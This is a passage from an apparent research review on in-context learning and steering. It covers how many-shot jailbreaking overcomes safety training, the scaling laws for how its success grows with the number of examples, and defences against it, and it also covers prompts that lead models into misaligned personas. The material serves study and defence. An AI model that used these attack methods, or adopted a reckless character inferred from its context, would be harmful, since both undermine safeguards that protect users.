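With $b=-6$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the log-odds are $-6+\sqrt N$, so behaviour tips at 36 demonstrations. A vector that adds 2 brings the tipping point down to 16, and one that subtracts 2 raises it to 64. The probability of an answer that fits the persona is $1/(1+e^{-\text{log-odds}})$:

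| Demonstrations | No steering | Steering shift of +2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 12% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% |
| 25 | 27% | 73% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 88% | 98% |

The same vector adds less than 2 percentage points to an empty prompt and 46 points to a prompt with 25 demonstrations. If the model is right, someone who tests a vector or an instruction only on short prompts could badly underestimate its effect on long ones.

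### The questionnaire experiments

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a given statement. The answer that fitted the persona was "Yes" for half of the questions and "No" for the other half, so a model couldn't score well just by agreeing. The prompts contained up to 128 answered questions. The team averaged the model's probabilities over 100 random prompts for each combination of prompt length and steering strength.

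They fitted the four constants separately for each persona and model. To test the fit, they left out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted the answers at those strengths. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98, and the correlation between predicted and observed tipping points was 0.97. These correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and both were 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The equation also fitted Llama-3.1-70B, which took on the personas after only a few demonstrations.

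Another test swapped the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" on financial news sentences. Llama-3.1-8B needed many more demonstrations to follow the new labels than to adopt a persona, but the held-out correlation was still 0.96. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

These are impressive fits for four constants, but the test is easier than "held-out" may suggest. The left-out steering strengths mostly lay between strengths used in the fit, and the persona and the prompt lengths were the same. The equation can therefore fill in a partly measured map of a model's behaviour. It can't give the tipping point of a new persona until someone has measured enough answers to estimate the constants. The model has several other limits:

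- It covers only one concept and its complement, while real concepts overlap. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering a model towards sadness also changes how strongly it believes in anger.
- It describes averages. If each prompt made the model switch suddenly, but at a different length, the average would still be a smooth curve. The tipping point is therefore a poor guide to any single conversation. Averages can also hide differences in how inputs respond to a vector. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a finding by Tan and colleagues (2024) that a vector can work on some inputs and fail or even reverse on others.
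- It breaks down at large steering strengths. In Llama-3.1-8B, the S-shaped response held for strengths between −3 and 3 on three personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two. Beyond that, the probability of a persona-matching answer drifted to 50%, even in long prompts.
- Steering had no clear effect on one model, phi-4-mini.

A plausible explanation for the drift to 50% is that the model starts responding to every question in the same way, which would match the persona on exactly half of this questionnaire. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes a result by Taimeskhanov and colleagues that, when the added vector is very large, the normalisation inside a transformer makes its response independent of the prompt.

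Why phi-4-mini didn't respond is less clear. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that it may encode belief non-linearly, that their method of making vectors may have failed, or that the model may not represent the concept at all. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports that changing only the source of a vector substantially changes how well it steers, and that the best sources are activations from when the model is about to produce or continue the behaviour. The failure of one vector is therefore weak evidence about what a model represents.

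### Whether a good fit shows beliefs

The constants in the equation have names from Bayesian statistics, but a good fit doesn't show that the model holds anything like a belief. For instance, Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived an S-shaped response to steering for a simplified model without assuming any beliefs.

In a more demanding test, Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models for 16 different outputs about each case, including probabilities, decisions and bets. The cases included questions such as whether a patient has kidney disease or whether a player in a game is secretly the werewolf. They then inferred a single number from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others. Because a single number can encode any behaviour if the mapping from number to output is flexible enough, they also required the chance of each choice to change in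 only one direction as the number rose. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

This is good evidence that it can be useful to describe capable models as having beliefs. But it concerns beliefs about facts, and Bigelow and colleagues' questionnaire measures only one kind of output, so it has no comparable check. Applying the stricter test to a persona would require showing that the log-odds estimated from yes-or-no answers also predict how the model gives advice or writes a story.

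A retrieval model can also produce nearly the same curve. Under a persona such as psychopathy, callous statements get "Yes" and kind ones get "No", so the questionnaire is a two-class labelling task much like the ones in which Gao and Gao found a lookup circuit. Suppose the lookup heads give the demonstrations a share $N/(N+60)$ of their attention, with the rest going elsewhere in the prompt, and that a full share would add 16 to the log-odds of the matching answer. Then

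$$\text{log-odds}=-6+\frac{16N}{N+60}$$

This curve also tips at 36 demonstrations:

| Demonstrations | Belief dynamics | Lookup |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| 16 | 12% | 7% |
| 36 | 50% | 50% |
| 64 | 88% | 91% |
| 100 | 98% | 98% |

The constants 60 and 16 are chosen to make the curves agree, but Bigelow and colleagues also fit their constants. The two formulas never differ by more than about 6 percentage points, so the shape of the curve is weak evidence for either mechanism. Their predictions would differ more for a persona with a much lower prior. With $b=-17$, belief dynamics predicts a tipping point at 289 demonstrations, while the lookup never reaches one because it can add at most 16 to $b$.

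The steering results are harder to explain by lookup alone. Gao and Gao can strengthen or weaken their circuit by adding a vector. If a vector only strengthened a lookup, its effect should grow with the number of demonstrations. The effect of the persona vectors instead fits a constant shift in log-odds, so they probably do something besides strengthening a lookup. However, they could simply push the model towards the matching answer without changing any belief about its character.

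### Curved representations

The equation also assumes that a straight line through activation space leads from one belief to another. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues tested this in *The Shape of Beliefs* (February 2026) by giving Llama-3.2-1B lists of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the spread at 100, the activations lay along a curve.

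The team then tried to steer the model from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500 by moving its activation halfway in a straight line towards the average activation for 700. The midpoint of a straight line between two points on a curve generally lies off the curve. The model's predictions did move to a mean of 500, but they became much more spread out, and so less certain, than intended. When the team steered along the curve instead, the spread stayed close to 100.

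Evidence in the prompt can also make a model's predictions less certain. When the numbers in a list switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the mean of the model's predictions adjusted quickly, but the predictions became more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. This uncertainty is reasonable after conflicting evidence, but straight-line steering produced the same kind of uncertainty when the operator wanted a confident prediction of 500.

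When concepts have an order, steering along a straight line can also skip the intermediate ones. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, steered Llama-3.1-8B from one day of the week to another. The most likely answer moved through the days in order when they steered along the fitted curve. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and words unrelated to the task sometimes became more likely than any single day.

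Curvature limits the belief-dynamics model but doesn't refute it, because a short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight. *PersonaManifold* (2026) reports that the straight and curved paths between some pairs of personas nearly coincide. For other pairs, the straight path crosses regions where no persona lies, and the model's behaviour becomes incoherent. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found, on artificial data, that the disadvantage of straight-line steering grew with curvature and steering strength. This is consistent with Bigelow and colleagues' equation holding only over a limited range of strengths.

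Prompts and vectors also differ in how strongly they affect each token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared a model's activations on the same sycophantic replies with and without the prompt that had produced them. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas a standard steering vector has the same strength at every token. A method they trained to set the strength token by token did better than existing steering methods on three benchmarks. Bigelow and colleagues measured only a one-word answer, so their questionnaire couldn't reveal this difference. A vector that has the same effect as 20 demonstrations on a yes-or-no question may match more or fewer demonstrations in a long reply.

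## Many-shot jailbreaking

Many-shot jailbreaking uses in-context learning to get around a model's safety training. A few examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests usually have little effect, but after hundreds, the model may answer a request it would normally refuse.

Anil, Durmus and colleagues reported the attack in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024). It had only just become practical, because context windows (the amount of text a model can read at once) grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million during 2023. The attack failed on Claude 2.0 with five examples but worked consistently with 256. About 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B give the harmful answers to yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy.

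### How the effect grows with the number of examples

Anil and colleagues tracked the negative log-probability of a harmful answer, averaged over many requests. The lower this number, the more likely the answer. It reveals an attack's progress even while harmful answers are still too rare to show up in samples. With $n$ examples in the prompt, it followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful answer})]=C\,n^{-\alpha}+K$$

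$C$ sets the starting level, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the model learns from the examples, and $K$ is a floor that more examples can't lower. If $K$ is zero, the curve is a straight line on log-log axes, where $C$ sets the intercept and $\alpha$ sets the slope.

Suppose $C=8$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $K=0$. Every fourfold increase in examples halves the negative log-probability, from 4 nats at 4 examples to 2 at 16 and 1 at 64. The table turns these values into probabilities and compares two ways in which safety training might change the curve:

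| Examples | Original curve | $C$ doubled | $\alpha$ halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 16 | 14% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 5.9% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 24% |

Doubling $C$ protects better against short attacks, but an attacker can undo it with four times as many examples. Halving $\alpha$ is much harder to undo, since the attacker would then need 65,536 examples instead of 256 to reach 61%.

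In Anil and colleagues' tests, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised the intercept and left the slope nearly unchanged, mostly matching the middle column. The researchers also trained models to give harmless answers to attacks of up to ten examples, then tested them on attacks of up to 30, with the same result. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, this kind of training only delayed the jailbreak.

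Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family needed fewer examples for the attack to succeed, and on many tasks their power laws had steeper slopes. This is expected if the attack uses the model's general ability to learn from a prompt, which also improves with size. Performance on six harmless benchmarks, including trivia and common-sense questions, followed power laws too. If the attack and ordinary in-context learning use the same mechanism, removing the vulnerability could damage ordinary in-context learning.

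However, the shape of the curve doesn't identify that mechanism. Anil and colleagues showed that two simplified mechanisms based on induction heads would produce power laws, but left testing them in real models to later work. The belief-dynamics formula for personas, in which each additional example adds less evidence, also describes a smooth rise in harmful answers as the prompt gets longer.

### A Bayesian version of the curve

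Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, replaced the power law with a formula whose constants have a meaning under task inference. In the simplest case, the model considers two tasks, such as "comply with everything" and "refuse harmful requests". After $n$ examples of compliance, the probability of another is

$$p(n)=\frac{\rho\,P_+^{\,Kn+1}+(1-\rho)\,P_-^{\,Kn+1}}{\rho\,P_+^{\,Kn}+(1-\rho)\,P_-^{\,Kn}}$$

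Here $\rho$ is the prior probability of the compliance task, and $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the per-example probabilities of a compliant answer under the compliance task and the refusal task. $K$ measures learning efficiency and is unrelated to the floor in the power law. At $K=1$, each example counts as one piece of evidence, and at $K=0.1$, ten examples equal one piece of evidence. The expression is an average of $P_+$ and $P_-$, weighted by the posterior probability of each task.

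This formula separates a model that is unlikely to start complying from one that has lost the ability to do so. Let $P_+=0.9$, $P_-=0.01$ and $K=0.1$, and suppose that a model starts with a prior of 1% for the compliance task. Safety training could cut that prior a hundredfold, or it could cut $P_+$ to 0.05, so that the model rarely produces a harmful answer even when it has settled on the compliance task:

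| Examples | Before training | Prior cut to 0.01% | $P_+$ cut to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 43% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 89% | 41% | 1.8% |
| 30 | 90% | 89% | 3.2% |
| 40 | 90% | 90% | 4.5% |

With the lower prior, the attack needs about ten more examples and then works as well as before, whereas with the lower $P_+$ the probability of compliance can never exceed 5%. A test without examples wouldn't distinguish the two trained models, since both would comply 1% of the time.

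To find out which of these changes training makes, Arora and colleagues trained small transformers on GINC, the synthetic data that Xie and colleagues generated from five hidden Markov models. They then fine-tuned the networks to favour one of the five and tried to bring back the other four with demonstrations. Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning strongly changed the networks' priors but had much less effect on their knowledge of each task. Larger networks needed more fine-tuning before their priors shifted.

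They repeated the experiment with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to raise the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. DPO changed what the networks had learned about the tasks more than supervised fine-tuning did. But it also damaged what they had learned about the task it was supposed to favour, and after enough DPO none of the formulas fitted well. So training can change more than the prior, at least in toy networks, though not always selectively.

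Arora and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning lowered the prior of harmful behaviour, but the posterior still rose close to its maximum as examples accumulated. They suggest that instruction tuning may use too little computation, compared with pretraining, to change what the model knows.

That reading depends on the Bayesian formula, which the data only slightly favour over the alternatives. On seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion weights, the Bayesian formula, two versions of the power law and a logistic curve all had average errors of 16% to 17%. On GINC, the Bayesian formula did best at predicting results for long prompts from those for short ones, with an error of 4.9% against 6.2% for the power law. Arora and colleagues say they haven't proved that language models are Bayesian. Under any of these formulas,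 the Llama comparison shows that a long prompt could still elicit the harmful behaviour after instruction tuning.

### Whether examples on other topics count

In a test that bears directly on retrieval, Anil and colleagues asked Claude 2.0 for help with deception after giving it examples that contained no deception. The attack failed when all the examples concerned discrimination, but it worked about as well as with examples of deception when they came from every other category. Most other categories showed the same pattern.

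This result favours the view that the model infers a character. An assistant that complies on one topic might have a single unusual gap in its principles, but one that complies across many topics is more likely to answer anything. Retrieval can explain the result only if the model matches requests by something as broad as harmfulness, or if a varied set of examples happens to include closer matches. But if the model matched requests by harmfulness, examples of discrimination should have worked as well.

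### Mixing harmless and harmful examples

The examples in these attacks have two things in common, since the assistant complies and the request is harmful. In June 2026, Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, separated the two by adding examples in which an assistant answers an ordinary, harmless request. They compared three hypotheses about what determines a model's answer to a new harmful request:

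- Total count: any compliance counts equally, so the model responds to the number of examples whatever they are about.
- Harmful count: only compliance with harmful requests counts, because the model already answers harmless ones.
- Joint count: both kinds count, but differently. Harmless examples might add to the effect of harmful ones (amplification) or reduce it (dilution).

The experiments tested four open models on 1,404 harmful requests, each with two random sets of examples, and a separate model judged whether each answer was a refusal. When the total number of examples was fixed at values between 4 and 128, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B generally complied more often as the share of harmful examples rose. For those three models, this rules out the total-count hypothesis, that compliance depends only on the total number of examples.

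Dai and Patel reject it for GPT-OSS-20B as well, but the evidence for that conclusion is weaker. The model's compliance stayed low in every condition, and when the harmless examples were rewrites of harmful requests, the differences weren't statistically significant at any length.

To decide between the other two hypotheses, Dai and Patel fixed the number of harmful examples, $N_h$, and varied the number of harmless ones, $N_b$. They fitted the answers with

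$$\text{log-odds of compliance}=\beta_0+\beta_1\log(N_h+1)+\beta_2\log(N_b+1)$$

The harmful-count hypothesis predicts that $\beta_2$ is zero. A negative value means dilution and a positive one means amplification:

| Model | Compliance without examples | $\beta_2$ | Effect of harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.18 | Dilution |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.20 | Dilution |
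| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.01 | None detected |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.03 | Slight amplification |

Going from no harmless examples to 31 lowers Gemma's log-odds of compliance by 0.20 × log 32, or about 0.7, which halves the odds. The harmful examples always came last in this test, so adding harmless ones didn't move them further from the request.

OLMo behaves as the simplest version of character inference predicts. A careful assistant and a reckless one would both explain how to bake bread, so only the harmful examples distinguish them. Simple retrieval instead predicts slight amplification, because a harmless example still shows compliance and should make compliance slightly more likely. GPT-OSS fits that prediction, but the effect is tiny.

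Neither account, in its simple form, predicts dilution. Dai and Patel suggest that harmless examples strengthen the model's belief in a helpful and harmless assistant. This would be Bayesian updating only if the requests counted as evidence along with the answers, since ordinary requests are more typical of conversations with an ordinary assistant. Retrieval can also explain dilution if attention heads copy the kind of answer, not just compliance, because harmless answers would then compete with harmful ones for limited attention. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

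Dai and Patel's results do count against matching by wording. They varied the harmful share again with two other sets of harmless requests. One set only sounded dangerous, and the other kept the sentence structure of the harmful requests but changed their content. In the three susceptible models, compliance still rose with the harmful share. These models therefore respond to whether a request is harmful, and they must work that out before they can either look up similar requests or infer a character from the requests.

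### The effect of preference training

OLMo's developers released checkpoints from several stages of post-training, so Dai and Patel could check when harmless examples stopped affecting compliance with harmful requests. After supervised fine-tuning, $\beta_2$ was +0.09, so 31 harmless examples raised the odds of compliance by nearly 40%. After DPO, $\beta_2$ was −0.01, and it did not change after a final stage of reinforcement learning, though that stage made the model comply less often overall.

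Before DPO, then, the model seems to have treated answering ordinary questions as mild evidence that the assistant does whatever anyone asks. Preference training separated general helpfulness from compliance with harmful requests, but it didn't stop harmful examples from jailbreaking the model. These results cover only one model family, and Dai and Patel leave open whether the model's internal representations changed along with its behaviour.

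### The influence of the latest examples

Given 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, all three susceptible models complied more often when the harmful ones came last than when they came first. The difference was 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Putting the harmful examples in the middle had about the same effect as putting them first, so a run of harmless examples just before the request seems to lower compliance.

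A Bayesian who assumes that one unchanging character produced all the examples would ignore their order. The label circuit that Gao and Gao traced has reader heads that attend more to late examples, so the stronger influence of late examples fits retrieval better. Task inference can also explain it if the character can change partway through a conversation, because the latest behaviour is then the best guide. That assumption is reasonable for dialogue but would need to be tested separately.

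Copying also seems to be independent of whether the model complies. Dai and Patel started every example answer with the same fixed phrase and counted how often the models repeated it. Llama repeated a neutral phrase in 87% of its refusals. When only a quarter of the 64 examples were harmful, Llama copied the phrase nearly as often as usual, yet complied 10.5 percentage points less often than with no examples. Gemma almost never used the phrase when it refused. An induction-like mechanism could explain why Llama repeats the phrase, but simple repetition can't explain when it complies.

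### Fine-tuning and input cleaning

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (April 2025) challenged the finding that fine-tuning does not change the slope. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations, including ordinary chats and attacks that ended in a proper refusal. They combined this with input cleaning, in which the company hosting the model strips the input of the special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. An attacker must then imitate the markers, and the training data included such imitations.

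The table shows how often one of their two judging models considered the answers appropriate, after the longest attacks that fitted reliably in the context window (28 examples for the third set of harmful questions and 48 for the others):

| Attack | No defence | Cleaning only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
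| Harmful questions, set 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults to the user | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

Fine-tuning also flattened the slope on all four sets. On three of them, harmful answers no longer became more likely as examples accumulated, but on the first set they still did, at a slower rate. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated by extrapolation that this attack would start working again at around 256 examples, about four times what the model's context window could hold. Their results contradict the claim that fine-tuning can change only the intercept, but they don't show that it protects a model with a much longer window.

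Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference between their results and those of Anil and colleagues to the imitation markers in their own training data. Without those markers, the protection didn't extend beyond the training set. In the Bayesian formula, such training might reduce $K$. If the model learns that a dialogue pasted in by a user isn't a record of its own behavior, each example becomes weaker evidence about its character. Cleaning relies on the same idea, although it would also disrupt a retrieval circuit that uses the markers to find earlier answers. Part of cleaning's success may be due to the model's small size. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that such a small model has trouble parsing unfamiliar markers, and Anil and colleagues found that changing the markers didn't flatten the slope on Claude 2.0.

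The fine-tuning did little harm to ordinary in-context learning. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original on a test of learning from examples to label digits as odd or even. It also refused fewer harmless requests. But in long, friendly conversations, one judge preferred the original model's answers 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22%, apparently because the fine-tuned model gave fewer explanations and lists.

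### A refusal after the request

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, proposed a defence in May 2026 that leaves the weights alone. The host adds one fixed example, a harmful request followed by a refusal, after the user's final request. These are the success rates of many-shot attacks on one set of harmful requests:

| Model | No defence | One refusal at the end |
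|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

The example's effect depended almost entirely on its placement. On Llama, the attack success rate was 58.0% with the example at the start of the prompt and 42.5% with the same example in the middle. Anil and colleagues had likewise found that refusals at the start had little effect, reducing the success rate of one long attack only from 61% to 54%.

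Chen and colleagues base the defence on implicit fine-tuning. Each harmful example supposedly acts like a training step towards compliance, and the refusal acts like a strong step back. They did find that the activations for a fixed harmful request moved steadily towards those for harmless requests as examples accumulated. But the explanation has two problems:

- Their approximation adds up the effects of the examples, and a sum doesn't depend on order, so it can't explain why placement matters so much.
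- They describe the refusal as shifting the activations at the request itself. In these models information flows only forwards, so text after the request can affect only later positions, including those where the answer begins.

The result fits recency-weighted retrieval better than character inference. The model has just read a harmful request followed by a refusal, and this latest example closely matches the request it must answer. If the model were inferring a character, one refusal should hardly outweigh dozens of examples of compliance, unless the model gave the latest evidence much more weight.

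The measured side effects were small. Llama's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 78.1% to 77.8%, and its rate of refusing harmless requests rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test. In one case, Qwen's rate of such refusals doubled, from 1.6% to 3.2%. The extra text added about 0.05 seconds to a long prompt. Chen and colleagues didn't report testing how well the models learn new tasks from demonstrations, where an extra example at the end might do the most harm.

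Chen and colleagues give 39.5% as Qwen's undefended rate with 32 examples, but elsewhere they give 22.0% for 32 examples and 39.5% for 256. They tested four existing kinds of attack, and an attacker who knew about the added refusal might find a way around it.

Examples of refusal can also weaken other protections. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined safety demonstrations with two kinds of system prompt and tested them against six jailbreaks, none of them many-shot. On average, the demonstrations made the model's answers safer by 2.0% when the system prompt gave it the role of a safe assistant, but less safe by 6.6% when the prompt set safe answers as a task.

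Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to Bayesian evidence for the role and the loss to reduced attention to the task instruction. The difference may be real, but this explanation uses a different mechanism for each result. Added text would draw attention away from a role description as much as from a task instruction.

### Warnings, screening and current models

The most effective defence that Anil and colleagues tested was a written warning before and after the user's prompt. It cut the success rate of a 205-example attack on Claude 2.0 from 61% to 2%. If the model treated the warning as just one more piece of evidence, a long enough attack should outweigh it, but 205 examples did not. The part after the prompt may have had more effect because it came late in the context, as Chen and colleagues' refusal did. Anil and colleagues left any harm the warning does to ordinary use for later work.

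Screening uses a separate system that reads the prompt and can block or change it. A screen based on the retrieval account would look only for examples that resemble the final request, so it would miss the attacks with varied topics. Screening can instead judge the whole conversation, or the answer itself, without relying on any account of in-context learning.

Developers now use separate systems of this kind. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with classifiers, AI systems that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity uses of the model. In a later system card, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. It says the classifiers still block some harmless uses, but fewer than they did when Fable 5 launched. OpenAI reports that new safety training has made GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions.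 These reports cover jailbreaks in general and don't give a success rate for many-shot attacks.

Resistance varies widely among the models that outside researchers have tested. Chen and colleagues used 256 examples against models with no added defence and measured success rates of 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. In Dai and Patel's tests, harmful examples had little effect on GPT-OSS-20B. But Gemma-4-31B, which Google DeepMind released in 2026, increased its compliance with harmful requests from 22.4% to 68.3% after 64 examples, three quarters of them harmful.

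## When a few narrow examples change unrelated answers

A many-shot jailbreak ends with a harmful request, so its examples always have something in common with that request. The two accounts are easier to tell apart when the last question is harmless and on another subject, as in the earlier case of bad medical advice followed by a question about tax. A harmful answer to the tax question would suggest that the model had inferred the adviser's character, because none of the examples closely matches that question.

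Researchers first saw this kind of spread after fine-tuning, when models trained on narrow harmful examples gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They called it emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

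Afonin and colleagues later found that narrow examples in a prompt can have the same effect with the weights unchanged. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Afonin and colleagues attribute the effect to a conflict between safety and following the context, and that instructions to put the context first make the effect stronger. Liu and colleagues point out that earlier prompts of this kind both showed the model harmful text and invited it to continue in the same way.

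### The same answers as demonstrations and as documents

To separate the two, Liu and colleagues drew ten sets of eight harmful answers about risky finance and ten sets of eight about extreme sports. They gave each set to Gemini 3.1 Pro in two forms. In the demonstration form, each user's question appeared under the heading "Prompt" and its answer under "Response", and the full prompt ended with an empty response for the model to fill in. In the document form, the same answers appeared word for word as excerpts to consult, without the users' questions.

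The model then answered 64 questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. A stricter set of 35 questions left out everything related to money, physical danger, health, crime or vulnerable people:

| Examples | Questions | Misaligned after demonstrations | Misaligned after documents |
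|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | All 64 | 30.6% | 0.6% |
| Finance | 35 unrelated | 28.6% | 1.1% |
| Sports | All 64 | 32.3% | 0.8% |
| Sports | 35 unrelated | 31.4% | 1.4% |

On the full set, the gap was 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports, and it was positive for all twenty sets of examples. Human raters who didn't know which form had produced an answer found nearly the same gap.

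The topic of the question made little difference. The figures imply a rate of about 33% on the 29 questions excluded from the strict set, only slightly higher than on the unrelated ones. For instance, when asked about feeling isolated after moving abroad, the model suggested learning a few basic phrases after seeing documents, but after seeing demonstrations it recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home. Retrieval by subject can't easily explain this. However, answers to only 21 or 22 of the 35 unrelated questions were more misaligned after demonstrations.

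Task inference can explain why the form matters. Suppose the prior odds that the assistant is a reckless adviser rather than a careful one are 1 to 9,999, and a reckless adviser is four times as likely as a careful one to give each harmful answer. Eight harmful answers multiply the odds by $4^8$, or 65,536, which raises the probability that the assistant is reckless to about 87%. But if other people wrote the answers and the assistant is only consulting them, the answers are equally likely whatever the assistant's character, so the odds don't change.

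### Whether a shared layout explains the gap

Retrieval could still explain the gap if the model matches layout instead of subject. An attention head might match the empty response at the end with the earlier responses and copy their tone. Liu and colleagues tested this by presenting one set of eight financial answers in eight ways:

| Presentation | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
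| Documents | 0% |
| Documents without their header | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue the pattern | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same request | 68.0% |

A question-and-answer layout had almost no effect when the labels presented the answers as something other than behaviour to continue. The effect also didn't require that layout, since it was largest for documents with a request to continue. These results rule out the simplest version of the layout explanation. An attention head could still match something more abstract, such as whether a passage shows how the assistant should answer, but the model would first have to infer what each passage was for.

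The request to continue asked the model to keep the style, attitude and decision rule of the earlier text. Liu and colleagues accept that ordinary instruction following could explain its effect. But the model still has to extract the attitude from some financial advice before it can apply it to a question about loneliness. The documents' content also mattered, since harmful documents with the request led to 54.3% misaligned answers on the unrelated questions for both finance and sports, while safe documents of matching length led to none.

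A written description of a misaligned persona, without any examples, worked about as well as harmful documents with the request. On the full question set, the description gave 68.8% misaligned answers for finance and 42.2% for sports, compared with 66.4% and 53.9% for the documents. Task inference predicts that a description can replace examples, since both are evidence about the same character, whereas similarity retrieval would have no examples to retrieve.

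One result fits poorly with character inference. Liu and colleagues also put the harmful answers into real earlier turns of the conversation, where the chat format marked them as the assistant's. Without a request to continue, only 4.8% of Gemini's later answers were misaligned for finance and 1.0% for sports. On the same questions, demonstrations typed into the prompt led to misaligned answers 53% to 68% of the time, depending on the template. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* argues that models tend to act consistently with behaviour shown in their context. If so, a record of the model's own behaviour should have had at least as much effect as typed examples.

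A plausible explanation is that the typed prompt looks like an unfinished document. The model would then infer that its task is to write the next entry in the character of whatever kind of adviser wrote the others, which need not be its own character. When the examples are real conversation turns, a new question looks like an ordinary request to the assistant, which post-training has taught the model how to answer.

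### Characters inferred from harmless facts

The harmful answers in these prompts still give the model a tone to copy. Berczi, Kim and colleagues avoided this in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* by using only harmless biographical facts. Their prompts contained questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's birthplace, daily habits and taste in music, but not his name. After about six facts, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler half the time. As the number of facts grew, its average alignment score fell from about 92 to 53 on five unrelated questions, and from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38.

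Nothing in the prompt expressed a harmful view, so the model must have used the facts to identify a person and drawn on what it had learned about him in pretraining. Kim, Berczi and Ududec extended the test to nine characters and thirteen models. Models fully took on harmless characters and showed almost no misalignment, while harmful characters led to misaligned answers at rates of up to 80%. The misalignment therefore depends on which character the model takes on.

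The method also failed in cases where task inference suggests it should. Even with up to 90 examples, lists of German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names produced essentially no change of character, although fine-tuning on the same lists had caused broad changes. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the examples must point to a character who is well represented in the pretraining text.

They also describe the effect as largely role-play, because the models recognise that the user wants them to take on a character. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) supports this with a truth probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. When a prompt or biographical examples led Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures, its statements changed but the probe's classification of them changed little.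 Fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment shifted the classification much more. It moved falsehoods that denied or endorsed historical atrocities up by 0.28 on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones.

This is compatible with task inference, because a novelist can work out what a villain would say without agreeing with the villain. But Sturgeon and colleagues didn't test narrow harmful advice in a prompt, so we can't conclude from their result that Gemini was playing a role in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

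### Similarity after fine-tuning

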